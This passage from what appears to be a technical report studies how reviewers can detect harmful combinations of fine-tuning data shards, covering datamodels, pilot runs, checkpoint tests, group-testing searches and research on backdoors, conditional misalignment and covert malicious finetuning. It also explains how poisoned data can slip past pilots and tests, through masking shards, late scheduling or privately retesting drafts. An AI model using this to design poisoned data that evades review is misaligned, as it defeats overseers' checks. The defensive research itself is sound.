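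The recorded predictions were of how accuracy would change if a model was trained on a smaller mix chosen with the map instead of all seven other kinds of exercise. None of the runs used for fitting had included all seven. Across eight cases, the predictions had a mean error of 2.31 points, compared with 6.20 for predicting no change. The two misses were predicted gains of 2.6 and 1.2 points. Accuracy fell by about 0.9 points in both cases, though neither fall was clearly different from zero. In a second test, the team used the map from Qwen3-32B to predict changes for four smaller Qwen3 models. The mean error over 12 cases was 2.28 points, compared with 4.64 for predicting no change.

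Eight and twelve are small numbers, and the cases overlap, since they involve the same three kinds of test and often the same model. But the method needs little compute. In a retrospective check on Qwen3-32B, maps fitted to only 24 runs, which take about 22 GPU-hours, kept 96% of the accuracy gain from the full set of runs.

The fixed budget of 6,000 examples is a more serious limitation for a reviewer, because adding a source takes examples away from the others, whereas joining shards keeps all of them. A mixture of the five lightly poisoned shards from earlier, limited to the size of one shard, would contain only about 100 poisoned documents and might show no effect. Siboni and Rostami also found that changing only the order of the examples could change accuracy when one source was harmful to the test, and none of the datamodels in this section accounts for order.

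### The methods compared

The numbers of runs are those used in the tests described above, not guarantees for other data.

| Method | What it assumes | Runs used | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial up to pairs or triples | Larger groups don't matter | 512 or 1,024 for 24 shards | Harm that needs a larger group |
| Sparse polynomial | Only a few terms matter | 512 or 1,024 for 24 shards | Redundant shards, and sets unlike those used for fitting |
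| Kernel | Similar sets have similar scores | 512 or 1,024 for 24 shards | Large groups, and a union far from every set used for fitting |
| Kernel with gradient estimates | The same, and that outputs change linearly with the parameters | 40 to 80 sets, with estimates in place of retraining | Behaviour with no gradient at the starting model |
| CP | v is a sum of a few products | 512 or 1,024 for 24 shards | Many requirements that several shards can meet |
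| Tensor train | A short list of numbers is enough at every point in the order | 512 or 1,024 for 24 shards | A poor order of the shards |
| Transfer map | Effects add up | 24 for seven candidate sources | Any combination effect |

### Combinations that no run contained

None of these studies measured harmful behaviour. They mostly measured accuracy, loss or the probability of a correct answer, which tend to change at least slightly with each training set, so most runs help to fit the datamodel. A rare harmful behaviour may stay at its baseline in nearly every run and rise sharply in the few others.

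Suppose harm needs ten particular shards out of 24. Even with 1,024 random halves, there is a 37% chance that no run contains all ten. Every measured rise above the baseline is then zero, apart from noise. A kernel fitted to those rises has weights of zero, so it forecasts no harm from the union. The tensor models can't do better, because the harmful product, which has rank one, and a function that is zero everywhere both match every run, and a penalty on large numbers favours the zero function.

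A datamodel can forecast the effect of an untested combination of shards if its structure relates that combination to ones the reviewer has tested. Suppose that the baseline rate of harmful answers is 0.05% and each of ten shards doubles it. Training on all ten then gives a rate of 51%. Adding up the single-shard effects forecasts only 0.55%, and including pairwise interactions raises the forecast to 2.8%. A CP model of rank one forecasts the rate correctly, since v is a single product. In theory, eleven runs are enough to fit it, one for the baseline and one for each shard. In practice, a test of 440 prompts can't distinguish 0.05% from 0.1%, so the reviewer would need runs on larger sets of shards, such as five together, which give a rate of 1.6%, or about seven harmful answers.

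Redundant shards provide another example. A reviewer has trained on three of the four pairs below, where the baseline is 0%:

| | With shard 3 | With shard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shard 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Shard 2 | 40% | Not trained |

If no run contains both shards 2 and 4, a ridge regression with pair terms sets their interaction to zero and forecasts 0%. A tensor train that carries only one number from the first two shards to the last two (rank 1) must make the second row a multiple of the first, so it forecasts 40%. If it carries two numbers, these results don't determine the missing entry. The 40% forecast therefore depends on the choice of rank, and a single run on shards 2 and 4 would test that choice.

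## Pilot runs on the whole training set

A datamodel can only estimate the effect of combinations that were missing from the runs used to fit it. One training run on all 24 shards includes all 276 pairs, all 2,024 triples and every larger group. This tests a fixed mixture directly, although it doesn't show which shards are responsible for any harm.

A pilot run helps the reviewer decide whether to approve the full run, so it has to use less compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a reviewer can reduce it by using a smaller model, training on a sample of the data, or stopping after fewer steps. Any of these can remove a combination effect, because the smaller model may be unable to learn the behaviour, the sample contains fewer poisoned examples, and the shorter run changes the parameters less.

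### How well small runs predict large ones

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten training sets and measured each model's loss on six test sets. Six of the training sets came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and data-selection methods produced the other four. The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated highly with those of models with 760 million, although the small models took 1/175 as much compute. The correlation was weaker on two tests of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for models that took 1/370 as much compute.

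On two other tests, the small models' losses followed those of the large ones even though the small models answered no better than chance. Loss can therefore reveal an effect of the data that does not yet show in a model's answers. A reviewer could similarly write some harmful answers in advance and record the probability the pilot model assigns to them, as well as counting the harmful answers it gives. Nobody seems to have tested this on a combination effect.

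This is good evidence for choosing between datasets by their average loss. But a reviewer needs to know how often a rare behaviour will occur, and a backdoor that affects one prompt in 10,000 would barely change the average loss.

A pilot run can miss a backdoor if it shrinks the training set along with the model. Khaddaj and colleagues set the amount of training data in proportion to model size, so their 57-million-parameter model, about 13 times smaller than the large one, also trained on about 13 times fewer tokens. If a union contained 500 poisoned documents, a pilot scaled down in this way would include about 38 of them, far fewer than the 100 to 250 that a backdoor needed in the experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues. Since that number hardly depended on model size, a reviewer worried about this kind of poison should shrink the model but keep all the data, even though this cuts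 compute by a factor of only 13 instead of 175.

### Sampling the data

Sampling can change what a model learns even when it preserves the proportions, as the regression formula for homeopathic learning shows. The table uses the earlier illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with perfectly matching clean data. L is the share of the trait that the model associates with the trigger.

| Share of the data | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | L |
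|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 50,000 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 500 | 10,000 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 250 | 5,000 | 0.14 |

These figures come from a toy model that illustrates the problem but doesn't forecast any real run. Nearly all of the fall in L comes from having fewer poisoned examples. With 5,000 poisoned examples and 5,000 clean ones, L would still be 0.63, but with 250 poisoned and 100,000 clean it would be 0.14. The penalty for changing the model's response to the trigger stays the same size, while fewer poisoned examples counteract it.

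The results of real runs also depend on the size of the training set. Clarke and colleagues report that the same poisoned fraction can produce a high rate of German answers in a large set and 0% in a small one. In real runs, this rate may fall more steeply than the formula predicts, since 400 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones already gave 0%.

In the formula, dividing a and c by 20 along with the data would bring L back to 0.76. Repeating the sample may be the closest practical equivalent. In the German experiment, ten passes over 105,000 lists gave rates of 72.0% and 76.7% in two sets of runs, compared with 84.0% from a single pass over ten times as many lists. Repetition therefore made up for most of the missing data, but it saved no compute because the number of steps was almost the same.

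A pilot on less hardware may also use smaller batches, and the formula doesn't account for batch size. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, Clarke and colleagues found no German answers in any of nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64. German answers peaked at 24%, 2% and 24% in the three runs with batches of 256, even though those runs took fewer steps. A reviewer who halves the batch size to fit a pilot onto one machine could prevent the backdoor from forming in the pilot.

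### Why a small learning rate can hide the effect

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that pilot runs can be very sensitive to it. They ranked 23 versions of a pretraining dataset by the loss of a 125-million-parameter model, then compared that ranking with one from a one-billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned separately for each version. When the small model used a standard learning rate, the two rankings differed greatly. For one pair of versions, slightly raising the small model's learning rate reversed which was better.

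Their remedy is to train the small model with a tiny learning rate. Lowering the rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001 raised the rank correlation with the large model to over 0.95. This makes a pilot much more useful for choosing data, but the reason a tiny learning rate works is a problem for anyone looking for combination effects.

Wang, Wu and colleagues explain the result with a single training step. Applied to a measure of harm f, the change after a step with learning rate η is approximately

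Δf ≈ −η ∇f·g + (η²/2) gᵀH_f g

Here g is the gradient of the training loss and H_f, as before, holds the second derivatives of f. At a tiny learning rate the first term dominates, and the rankings become stable because the second no longer interferes. Now let g be the sum of two shards' gradients, g_A + g_B. The first term splits neatly into one part for each shard. The second contains

η² g_Aᵀ H_f g_B

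which is the same kind of pair term as in the corrected influence scores. Dividing the learning rate by ten divides the separate effects by ten but the interaction by a hundred.

The earlier example with f = xy shows the same thing over a whole run. If a pilot moves each parameter by 0.1 instead of 1, f ends at 0.01 instead of 1, whereas a behaviour that depended on x alone would still reach 0.1. A behaviour that required three such shifts would reach only 0.001. Stopping early has the same effect as a low learning rate, because both reduce the total movement. This is an inference from a simplified case, since Wang, Wu and colleagues measured loss, not harm. A reviewer should therefore run at least one pilot with the main run's learning rate, even if another with a tiny rate is better for ranking sources.

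Experiments with risky financial advice show that training settings can also change whether a model appears safe. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on this advice with and without an inoculation prompt. At a low learning rate, the inoculation prompt reduced the share of misaligned answers to ordinary prompts from 54.0% to 11.3%. At a rate 80 times higher, it had no such effect. The two setups also differed in batch size and in the parameters they added to the model, so the learning rate may not be the only cause. Still, a pilot with the first setup would have poorly predicted the results of a main run with the second.

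### Behaviours that a small model doesn't learn

Even with all the data and the right settings, the pilot model may be too small to show the effect. Gu, Lyu and colleagues trained models on invented biographies mixed with web text, then tested how many facts from the biographies each model had memorised (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, 2025). For a given mixture, models below a certain size memorised almost nothing. Above that size, accuracy rose quickly to over 60%.

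The share of biographies also had a threshold. Models with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them when biographies made up 25% of the data or less. At a share of 20%, accuracy was still near zero after a model had trained long enough to see each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, because a small model reduces its loss more by learning about web text and only a larger one has room for the biographies too. They found the same sudden change in the loss, so recording probabilities instead of answers wouldn't necessarily give an earlier warning.

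Their threshold is at least predictable, since the share a model needs follows a power law in model size. Developers could in principle run pilots at several sizes to find the threshold for small models and extrapolate it to the main one, but a single pilot below the threshold would not reveal that a threshold exists.

All of this concerns facts and arithmetic. There is less evidence on unwanted behaviour, and it is mixed. Clarke and colleagues report that, in the original study, the archaic bird names that gave GPT-4.1 a broad 19th-century persona had no significant effect on Qwen3-8B. Dubiński and colleagues trained two OpenAI models on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. When the test prompts mentioned a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o only 0.3%. These models differ in more than size, so the results show only that the choice of pilot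 model matters.

By contrast, Hunter, Terry and colleagues found that the same training had fairly similar effects on different models, and Chen and colleagues, using a variance analysis, attribute more of the differences in misalignment to the dataset than to the model. Chen and colleagues also come closest to testing whether pilots predict misalignment. They gave a language model a table of how weaker models had behaved after fine-tuning on the same data, and asked it to forecast the behaviour of a stronger one. It did worse than their decomposed forecaster, which uses the training data instead of the table. This result partly depends on how well the language model used the table, so it doesn't prove that the weaker models' results were uninformative. But it suggests that a reviewer who has run a small pilot should still read the data.

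Harm in a pilot is therefore a stronger reason to reject a union than a clean result is to approve it.

### Harm that standard tests miss

A pilot run can produce a model with the harmful behaviour that still passes, because the reviewer didn't ask the questions that trigger it. The models that gave bad answers only about fishing trips, or only in Python format, showed conditional misalignment, which appears only on prompts that resemble some of the training data.

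Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, which seemed to repair it. One such model gave misaligned answers to standard questions about 0.1% of the time and did no worse than the original on a truthfulness test. With a system prompt requesting answers in a code template, the rate across models was still low, at 0.41%, but about ten times the rate without the prompt. In the model they examined most closely, these misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. Reviewers should therefore check the results for each question as well as the average.

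The cues can be hard to guess. In another experiment, the team added an inoculation prompt about roleplaying to the training set that contains the 90 answers from Hitler's biography. Without a system prompt, most of the models almost never gave their name as Hitler, even when the question used the unusual format from the training data. With the inoculation prompt, they did so nearly every time. Even a system prompt with an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character brought the persona back. So did "When roleplaying, be funny!", but the rate was 0% for some models and 90% for others that differed only in the random seed, so a single pilot run could easily have missed the problem.

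Such links between style and behaviour can form without poisoned data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can learn accidental associations because each dataset in its fine-tuning mix has its own format and purpose. For example, a model can reject true facts when a question has a particular form. The researchers found unintended behaviours of this kind in frontier models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

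### Testing with cues from each shard

Dubiński and colleagues point out that somebody who doesn't know the misaligned data is unlikely to guess its cues, and that trying every possible trigger may be impractical. But a reviewer of training data can read the shards. The reviewer can list the names, system prompts, answer formats and topics that are common in one shard but rare in the others, then add each to the standard test questions.

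The questions should otherwise be unrelated to the shard's task. With the number lists, for example, the useful test is to put "Michael" before an ordinary request for a story. Asking Michael's model for more numbers would produce only numbers, and asking it for a story without the name would produce English.

The pilot model's behavior with each cue needs to be compared with its behavior without the cue and with the original model's behavior with the cue. The comparison with the original model is necessary because some prompts make any model behave worse. When Dubiński and colleagues tested models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, they ran the same system prompts on the original GPT-4.1 and on a version trained on secure code. They found that even an instruction to be "maximally truth-seeking" elicited misalignment only in the models trained on insecure code.

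Three cues from each of 24 shards make 72 conditions. At 440 questions per condition, the pilot model gives 31,680 answers, which takes far less compute than another training run. But with so many conditions, some may look bad by chance. If the true rate is 2% in all of them, there is about a 25% chance that at least one will have a measured rate of 4% or more. The reviewer should repeat the suspicious conditions with new questions before drawing a conclusion.

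Cues can also be broader than a phrase. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study in which safety training on chat-style prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model carried out tasks with tools. If a shard contains transcripts of coding agents, the reviewer needs to test the pilot as a coding agent. For cues that nobody thought to list, the reviewer can use SURF, a tool from Murray and colleagues that searches a trained model for unintended behaviours without access to its parameters.

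### Checkpoints during the main run

After approving the main run, a reviewer can apply the same tests to checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save during training. A checkpoint comes from a run with the real model size, batch size and learning rate, so testing it avoids most of the errors of a pilot. But by then the developer has already paid for part of the run, and any harmful model the tests reveal already exists.

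How early the warning comes depends on the order of the data. Suppose that the union contains 500 poisoned documents, evenly shuffled, and that a backdoor needs somewhere between 100 and 250. The model will have seen 100 of them after a fifth of the run and 250 after half. A test at the halfway point would then probably find the backdoor while half the compute was still unspent. If the poisoned documents are all in a source that the developer has scheduled for the end, every earlier checkpoint will be clean. (The thresholds come from complete training runs, so the timing is only a rough inference.)

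A model can also learn a behaviour and then lose it during training. All nine of Clarke and colleagues' Gemma runs with the German backdoor learned it within the first few passes through the data, but six lost it between the 7th and 16th pass. A test at the end would have found the backdoor in only three models. The other six may be harmless in their final form, but a developer who stopped training early or released an intermediate checkpoint would have released a model with the backdoor.

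When a model is trained in stages, a reviewer should test it at the end of each stage. The most important test is the one before any final round of safety training, because that training can leave a model misaligned in ways that ordinary questions don't reveal, as the 10,000 helpful conversations did with GPT-4o.

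## Finding which shards combine to cause the harm

If a pilot run or a checkpoint shows that a union is harmful, the reviewer has to work out which shards are responsible. Nobody can train on every combination, since 1,000 shards form 166,167,000 triples. But the reviewer can start from the union, which is already known to be harmful, and find a single harmful triple in about 30 training runs if several assumptions hold.

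### Testing pools of shards

In ordinary group testing, a laboratory mixes samples from many people and tests the mixture, which tests positive if at least one person is infected. The reviewer's problem is a variant called group testing for complexes. *Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) illustrates it with substances that are dangerous in certain combinations. A mixture tests positive if it contains every member of at least one dangerous combination.

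Here the samples are shards and the mixture is a training set. The test is a training run followed by a measurement of v. The reviewer counts it as positive if the rate of harmful answers exceeds a threshold chosen beforehand, such as 20%.

Other papers call the same problem learning a hidden hypergraph. A hypergraph is a graph whose edges can join any number of points, rather than just two. Each shard is a point, each harmful combination is an edge, and each training run shows whether the chosen points include all the points of at least one edge.

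### One triple among 1,000 shards

Suppose that a reviewer numbers the shards in any order, and that harm requires shards 137, 402 and 871. The reviewer uses binary search to find the smallest n for which training on shards 1 to n causes harm. The first 500 shards are harmless, so the reviewer tries the first 750, which are also harmless, and then the first 875, which are harmful. After ten runs, the reviewer knows that the first 870 shards are harmless and the first 871 are harmful, so shard 871 belongs to the combination.

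The reviewer then discards every shard after 871, keeps 871 in all later runs, and searches the prefixes of what remains:

| Kept in every run | Shards searched | Runs | Shard found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000 | 10 | 871 |
| 871 | 1 to 870 | 10 | 402 |
| 871 and 402 | 1 to 401 | 9 | 137 |

That makes 29 runs. A reviewer who doesn't know the size of the combination needs three more runs, one after each search, to check whether the shards found so far cause harm without any others. No method can guarantee an answer in fewer than 28 runs, because 27 yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 134,217,728 combinations. If the shards are equally large, the 29 runs take about as much compute as 13 runs on the union, because the later prefixes are short.

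The halving step is part of an algorithm in *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues, 2016). QuickXPlain, a widely used method for finding a minimal set of contradictory rules, also carries the members it has found into later tests. Its user can also name a "background", a set of items that aren't under suspicion and stay in every test (Rodler, 2020, *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*). A reviewer could put trusted instruction data in the background, and the method would then find a set of shards that is harmful together with that data and perhaps harmless without it.

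A reviewer who only wants to repair the union can use fewer runs by searching for the shortest prefix whose removal stops the harm, rather than the shortest prefix that causes it. That prefix ends at shard 137, and an eleventh run, on the union without 137, confirms that removing this shard alone is enough. But which shard the search finds depends on how the shards are numbered. In the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues, removing the clean lists stops the backdoor just as well as removing the poisoned ones. A reviewer who removed the clean lists would leave the poisoned lists in the collection, where a later batch of clean lists could activate the backdoor.

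### More than one harmful combination

D'yachkov and colleagues prove that an adaptive search, one that uses earlier results to choose later tests, can find all the harmful combinations in about

s·l·log₂(t)

tests, where t is the number of shards, s the largest possible number of harmful combinations, and l the largest possible number of shards in one. For one triple among 1,000 shards, this gives 30. For five triples, it gives 150.

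The formula leaves out some work that doesn't grow with t. After finding one triple, the reviewer has to test three sets, each with a different member of the triple deleted. Deleting all three members at once could miss a second combination that shares a member with the first. After finding four triples with no shards in common, there are 3⁴ = 81 sets, each missing one member of every triple. For a few triples among a thousand shards, this extra work can exceed the 150 runs.

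If shards 1 and 2 are harmful together, every set containing 1, 2 and 3 is also harmful, so this kind of test can't show whether the triple has an effect of its own. Austhof, Reyzin and Tani (2025) therefore note in *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* that the general problem has a unique answer only when no harmful combination contains another. This hardly matters for a repair, because separating shards 1 and 2 also breaks up the triple.

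When shards can replace one another, the number of harmful combinations grows quickly, but the number of runs needed to find them doesn't have to. Suppose any of five shards causes harm together with any of five others. That makes 25 harmful pairs, for which the general formula gives about 500 runs. Bui and Scarlett (2023), in *Concomitant Group Testing*, show how to use this structure to reduce that number. The reviewer first finds one harmful pair, then keeps one of its members in every run and looks for all the shards that can replace the other. This is ordinary group testing, because a single replacement is enough to make a run positive. Doing this for both members, with binary search for each replacement, takes about 110 runs.

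### Choosing all the runs in advance

An adaptive search is slow because each run has to wait for the one before. If a pilot run takes a day, 29 runs take about a month. A reviewer with enough hardware may prefer to choose all the training sets at the start and train on them in parallel.

For one triple among 1,000 shards, the reviewer could train on 89 random sets that each include any given shard with probability 3/4. All three shards in the triple appear in every harmful set, and there is at least a 95% chance that no other shard does. This takes three times as many runs as the adaptive search and about five times as much compute, but it could finish in a day. A compromise is to test nine prefixes at once, which narrows the range tenfold each round and takes 81 runs over nine rounds.

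Fixed designs need many more runs when there are many harmful combinations. To be certain of identifying s combinations of l shards each, the reviewer needs what D'yachkov and colleagues call a cover-free code. For any l shards and any s others, at least one run must include all of the first group and none of the second. The number of runs grows roughly as s^(l+1), apart from a logarithmic factor. Doubling the number of harmful triples therefore multiplies the runs by about 16, but only doubles the adaptive bound.

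Most of those tests are needed only to allow for the worst possible arrangement of combinations. Austhof and colleagues show that if harmful triples are sparse and scattered at random, the number of fixed tests needs to grow only in proportion to the number of harmful triples. The method in *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (Pham and Ta, 2026) needs about as many tests but can identify the triples from the results faster when they are sparse enough. Harmful combinations in training data are probably not scattered at random, though. One poisoned shard may combine with every clean shard that resembles it, so the combinations would share members.

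### Vetting mixtures that nobody has chosen yet

The searches described so far start from a harmful union or assume that extra shards can't hide the harm. But a reviewer may have a clean union and need to know whether some future mixture drawn from it would be harmful. Training on the union won't reveal the harm if one shard masks the effect of others, as shard E did in the invented example at the start.

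One approach is to train on random halves of the shards until every small combination has been in at least one run. With 100 shards there are 161,700 triples, and a random half contains any given triple with probability 1/8. After m runs, the expected number of triples that no run has contained is

161,700 × (7/8)^m

At m = 90, the expected number of triples that no half contains falls below one. Some choice of 90 halves must therefore contain every triple, and a computer can redraw the halves until it finds such a choice before any training starts. For sets of five, there are 75,287,520 combinations and a random half contains a given one with probability 1/32, so about 570 runs are needed. Since each run uses half the data, 90 runs take as much compute as 45 runs on the union, and 570 take as much as 285.

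If one of the halves is harmful, the reviewer can start a prefix search from that half. With 50 shards, finding a triple then takes about 18 more runs.

If all 90 halves are clean, the reviewer still can't conclude that every triple is harmless. A run on the whole union also contains every triple, and the halves are an improvement only because of what they leave out. The run that contained a particular triple may also have contained the shard that masks it. Ruling this out takes more runs:

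| What at least one run must do, for every possible choice | Runs on random halves of 100 shards |
|---|---|
| Include three given shards | About 90 |
| Include three given shards and leave out one other | About 260 |
| Include three given shards and leave out two others | About 640 |

The last two rows use cover-free codes again. For a triple and one masking shard, including each shard with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2 lowers the number of runs from about 260 to about 150, though each run is larger.

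Even these designs test each shard only at its original size. A developer who later repeats one source seven times, as the Olmo team did with its best web text, creates a mixture that none of the runs covered. A harmful combination can also go undetected because of the random seed or because the test questions didn't include the right trigger.

### Noisy results

Methods for finding which shards combine to cause harm come mostly from mathematics and software testing, where tests are quick and usually give the same result when repeated. Delta debugging, for example, finds which parts of a program or its input cause a failure. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) lists three assumptions behind it: adding parts never removes the failure, there is a single cause, and every test has a definite result. Tao and Xue acknowledge that these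 assumptions can fail even for software. Training runs are likely to violate all three.

Noise is a serious problem for binary search because one wrong result sends the search to the wrong half. If each run has a 5% chance of a wrong result, the chance that all 30 are right is only 21%. Training each set with three seeds and taking the majority result raises this to 80%. Five seeds raise it to 97% but require 150 runs.

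A fixed threshold also makes the classification of borderline sets unreliable. In one of the German experiments, Clarke and colleagues report rates between 28.0% and 70.0%, so with a 50% threshold, some of those models would count as harmful and others as clean.

The results often show where a search went wrong. If a harmful prefix wrongly tests clean, every later result will be harmful, and the search will end at the next shard. If a clean prefix wrongly tests harmful, every later result will be clean. Each search ends with two sets that differ by one shard, one that tested clean and one that tested harmful, so the check that takes the least compute is to retrain on those two sets with several new seeds.

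*Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Johnston and Nickell, 2021) addresses the same problem in software tests that sometimes fail for no reason. It warns that plain binary search is unreliable there and that repeating every step requires many more test runs. Its algorithm gives each possible location of the fault a probability, starting higher for more suspicious changes, and updates the probabilities after each test. A misleading result therefore makes the right location less likely without ruling it out. In a trial on over 13,000 broken tests at Google, the algorithm located faulty changes more accurately than ordinary binary search. Those searches were for one faulty change in a known sequence, though, so the benefit for combinations is less certain.

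### Harm that disappears when shards are added

The search assumes that v is monotone. A harmless set with a harmful subset is a clear sign that it isn't, as happened when too much clean data suppressed the German backdoor.

The prefix search is still useful in such cases. It continues until a run on the found shards alone is harmful, so the set it returns always causes harm. But the set may include unnecessary shards, because a shard that was essential alongside hundreds of others may make no difference once they are gone. The reviewer should therefore test the final set without each member in turn, which takes three runs for a triple. If the harm disappears every time, the set is what Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, call 1-minimal. Without monotonicity, even a 1-minimal set can contain a smaller harmful set that can be found only by removing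 two members at once.

Cleve and Zeller's version of delta debugging guarantees a 1-minimal result without assuming monotonicity, but it can need up to n² + 3n tests, which is 648 for 24 shards and over a million for 1,000. If v is monotone, many of those tests are unnecessary, because every subset of a clean set must also be clean. Tao and Xue skip such tests with a probability that depends on how well earlier results fit monotonicity. Combining this method with an existing tool, CHISEL, reduced the time to shrink failing programs by 59.2%. A reviewer could use the same rule to decide which training runs to skip, but each wrong skip could hide a masked combination.

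### Dose and order

Removing shards also changes the amount of training and the number of poisoned examples. In the bird-name experiment with Gemma, cutting the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 while keeping the total number of examples the same lowered the persona rate from 77.3% to 7.7%.

When harm depends on dose, the rate usually rises over several prefixes instead of jumping at one shard. The search then stops wherever the rate crosses the threshold, which may be at a shard no different from its neighbours. *Efficient and error-tolerant schemes for non-adaptive complex group testing* (2019) extends the theory to tests that are positive when a set contains enough members of a combination, instead of all of them. The earlier example of five lightly poisoned shards, any three of which are harmful together, is such a case. A prefix search would return three of the five. Removing one of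 those would leave four shards that are still harmful together, so the reviewer has to retrain after each repair.

Repeating the search with the shards in a new order helps separate essential shards from interchangeable ones. Suppose the German backdoor needs the poisoned shard and any eight of twenty clean shards. Every search returns the poisoned shard, along with eight clean shards that often differ from one search to the next.

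Replacing removed shards with filler would keep the training set the same size, but the filler may not be neutral. Alpaca's general instructions, for example, had no effect when they replaced the clean number lists but increased misalignment in the reward-hacking experiment. The reviewer could instead repeat the remaining data, which keeps the number of training steps constant but reduces the number of distinct examples.

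The reviewer should shuffle the examples in every run so that the shards' numbering affects only the search, not the training. If the model trained on the shards in numbered order, each run would change when it saw the data as well as which data it saw. If two shuffles of the same set give different results with several seeds each, order matters, and a list of shards can't fully describe the cause. For pipelines with several training stages, the reviewer can treat the same shard in two stages as two separate items.

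### Grouping shards

Cleve and Zeller split a 178,000-line update to GDB, a debugging program, into 8,721 pieces and needed 470 tests to find the one that caused a failure. Grouping the pieces by file and directory reduced this to 289 tests, and grouping them by function reduced it to 97.

Grouping shards will probably save a reviewer less than grouping saved in the GDB case. There, most arbitrary subsets of the pieces didn't produce a working program, so the tests had no result, and grouping helped by keeping related pieces together. Most subsets of training data can at least train a model, and binary search already tests shards in large groups.

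Grouping saves runs when the reviewer has a good idea of what caused the harm. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 shards look suspicious, perhaps because their examples have the same unusual format. The reviewer trains on those 20 first. If the result is harmful, finding a triple among them takes at most 15 more runs, so the total is 16 instead of 30. If the result is clean, the reviewer has used one extra run. The reviewer could also choose the 20 using a fitted interaction model or influence scores.

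Software testers can express such suspicions as probabilities. *BayesFLo* (2024) uses test results and prior knowledge to estimate the probability that each possible combination of settings caused a failure. In one case, 149 combinations of two or three settings could have explained a failure. When the analysis treated two of the settings as more suspicious, the true cause, a combination of three, ranked first with a probability of 0.65, followed by candidates at 0.42 and 0.14.

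The best way to group shards depends on the mechanism. Grouping the German number lists by format puts the poisoned and clean lists together, so a single run on that group would reveal the backdoor. Grouping by source would probably separate them, and each group would pass when tested alone. For a persona built from scattered facts, grouping by the person the facts describe may work better than grouping by source or format.

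Grouping can also hide harm. If a masking shard is in the same group as a shard it masks, every run includes both or neither, and the harm never appears. A reviewer who tests only combinations within groups will miss harmful combinations of shards from different groups. Testing two groupings, such as one by source and one by format, lowers both risks, because few pairs of shards will share a group in both.

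### What has been tried on training data

No published study seems to have used an adaptive search to find harmful combinations in fine-tuning data. The run counts above are mathematical results, and the evidence that such searches work in practice comes from software.

Existing methods for tracing harmful behaviour in language models mostly rank training examples individually. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares the model's internal activations on prompts that show the behaviour with those on each training example. Removing the top-ranked examples from a set of 30,000 reduced harmful responses by 63%, and switching their preference labels reduced them by 78%. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 clean ones and identified the harmful ones with nearly 100% precision. But those examples were openly harmful and the clean data had little effect on safety,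 so the test doesn't show whether the method could find a pair of shards that are harmful only together.

Lin et al. come closer to finding harmful combinations, because they detect poisoned data by retraining on random subsets. In one experiment with three attacks, 96% to 97% of the examples they flagged were actually poisoned, and they found between 65.5% and 89.5% of the poisoned examples. To make the method practical on a dataset with 300,000 users, they divided the users by time into 300 groups of 1,000. However, their method estimates the average effect of each example or group and doesn't look for combinations.

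Developers also find problems by inspecting the data. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a team whose pilot models gave repetitive answers to greetings and common questions. AI agents traced the suspect data through six pipelines and more than 30 processing stages, while people decided what to investigate first and which fixes to approve. The team traced one fault to an open question-and-answer collection with many questions asking "Does this sentence make sense?" Inspection works only for faults that are visible in the data.

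The German number lists would be a good first test of the search, because the poisoned shard is already known. A researcher could split the 100,000 clean lists into twenty shards, add the poisoned shard at a random position, and check whether repeated searches always return it.

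## Reviewing data whose designer knows the tests

A harmful combination can arise by accident, or someone who knows how the reviewer will test the data can design it. If a test catches 90% of harmful datasets, an accidental one has a 10% chance of passing. But a designer who can run the test in private will submit only a dataset that has already passed. If the results are independent, a designer who tests 22 harmful drafts has a 90% chance of finding at least one that passes.

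### Accidents and designs

Murray and colleagues traced several unintended behaviours in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its fine-tuning data. One maths source makes up 6.8% of that data. LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, appears in 23% of its questions but in only 0.07% of those in the other maths sources, and 65% of its answers use sympy, a Python package for algebra. When the researchers added LaTeX to other maths questions, Tülu 3 used sympy 50% more often. It also made more mistakes, because it can't run Python and invented the package's output. LaTeX became a trigger for sympy partly because the other maths sources hardly used LaTeX.

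Another source teaches the model to correct false assumptions. About 250 of its questions resemble "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the model learned to reject true statements in the same form, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing those examples or adding similar questions about real inventions reduced the problem. Removing the whole source also made the model less likely to contradict facts. Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that the datasets interact, although an additive effect could also explain it.

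A reader can find accidents like these because nobody tried to hide them. Halawi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* that data can be designed to pass inspection and still produce a harmful model.

### When an AI system designs the data

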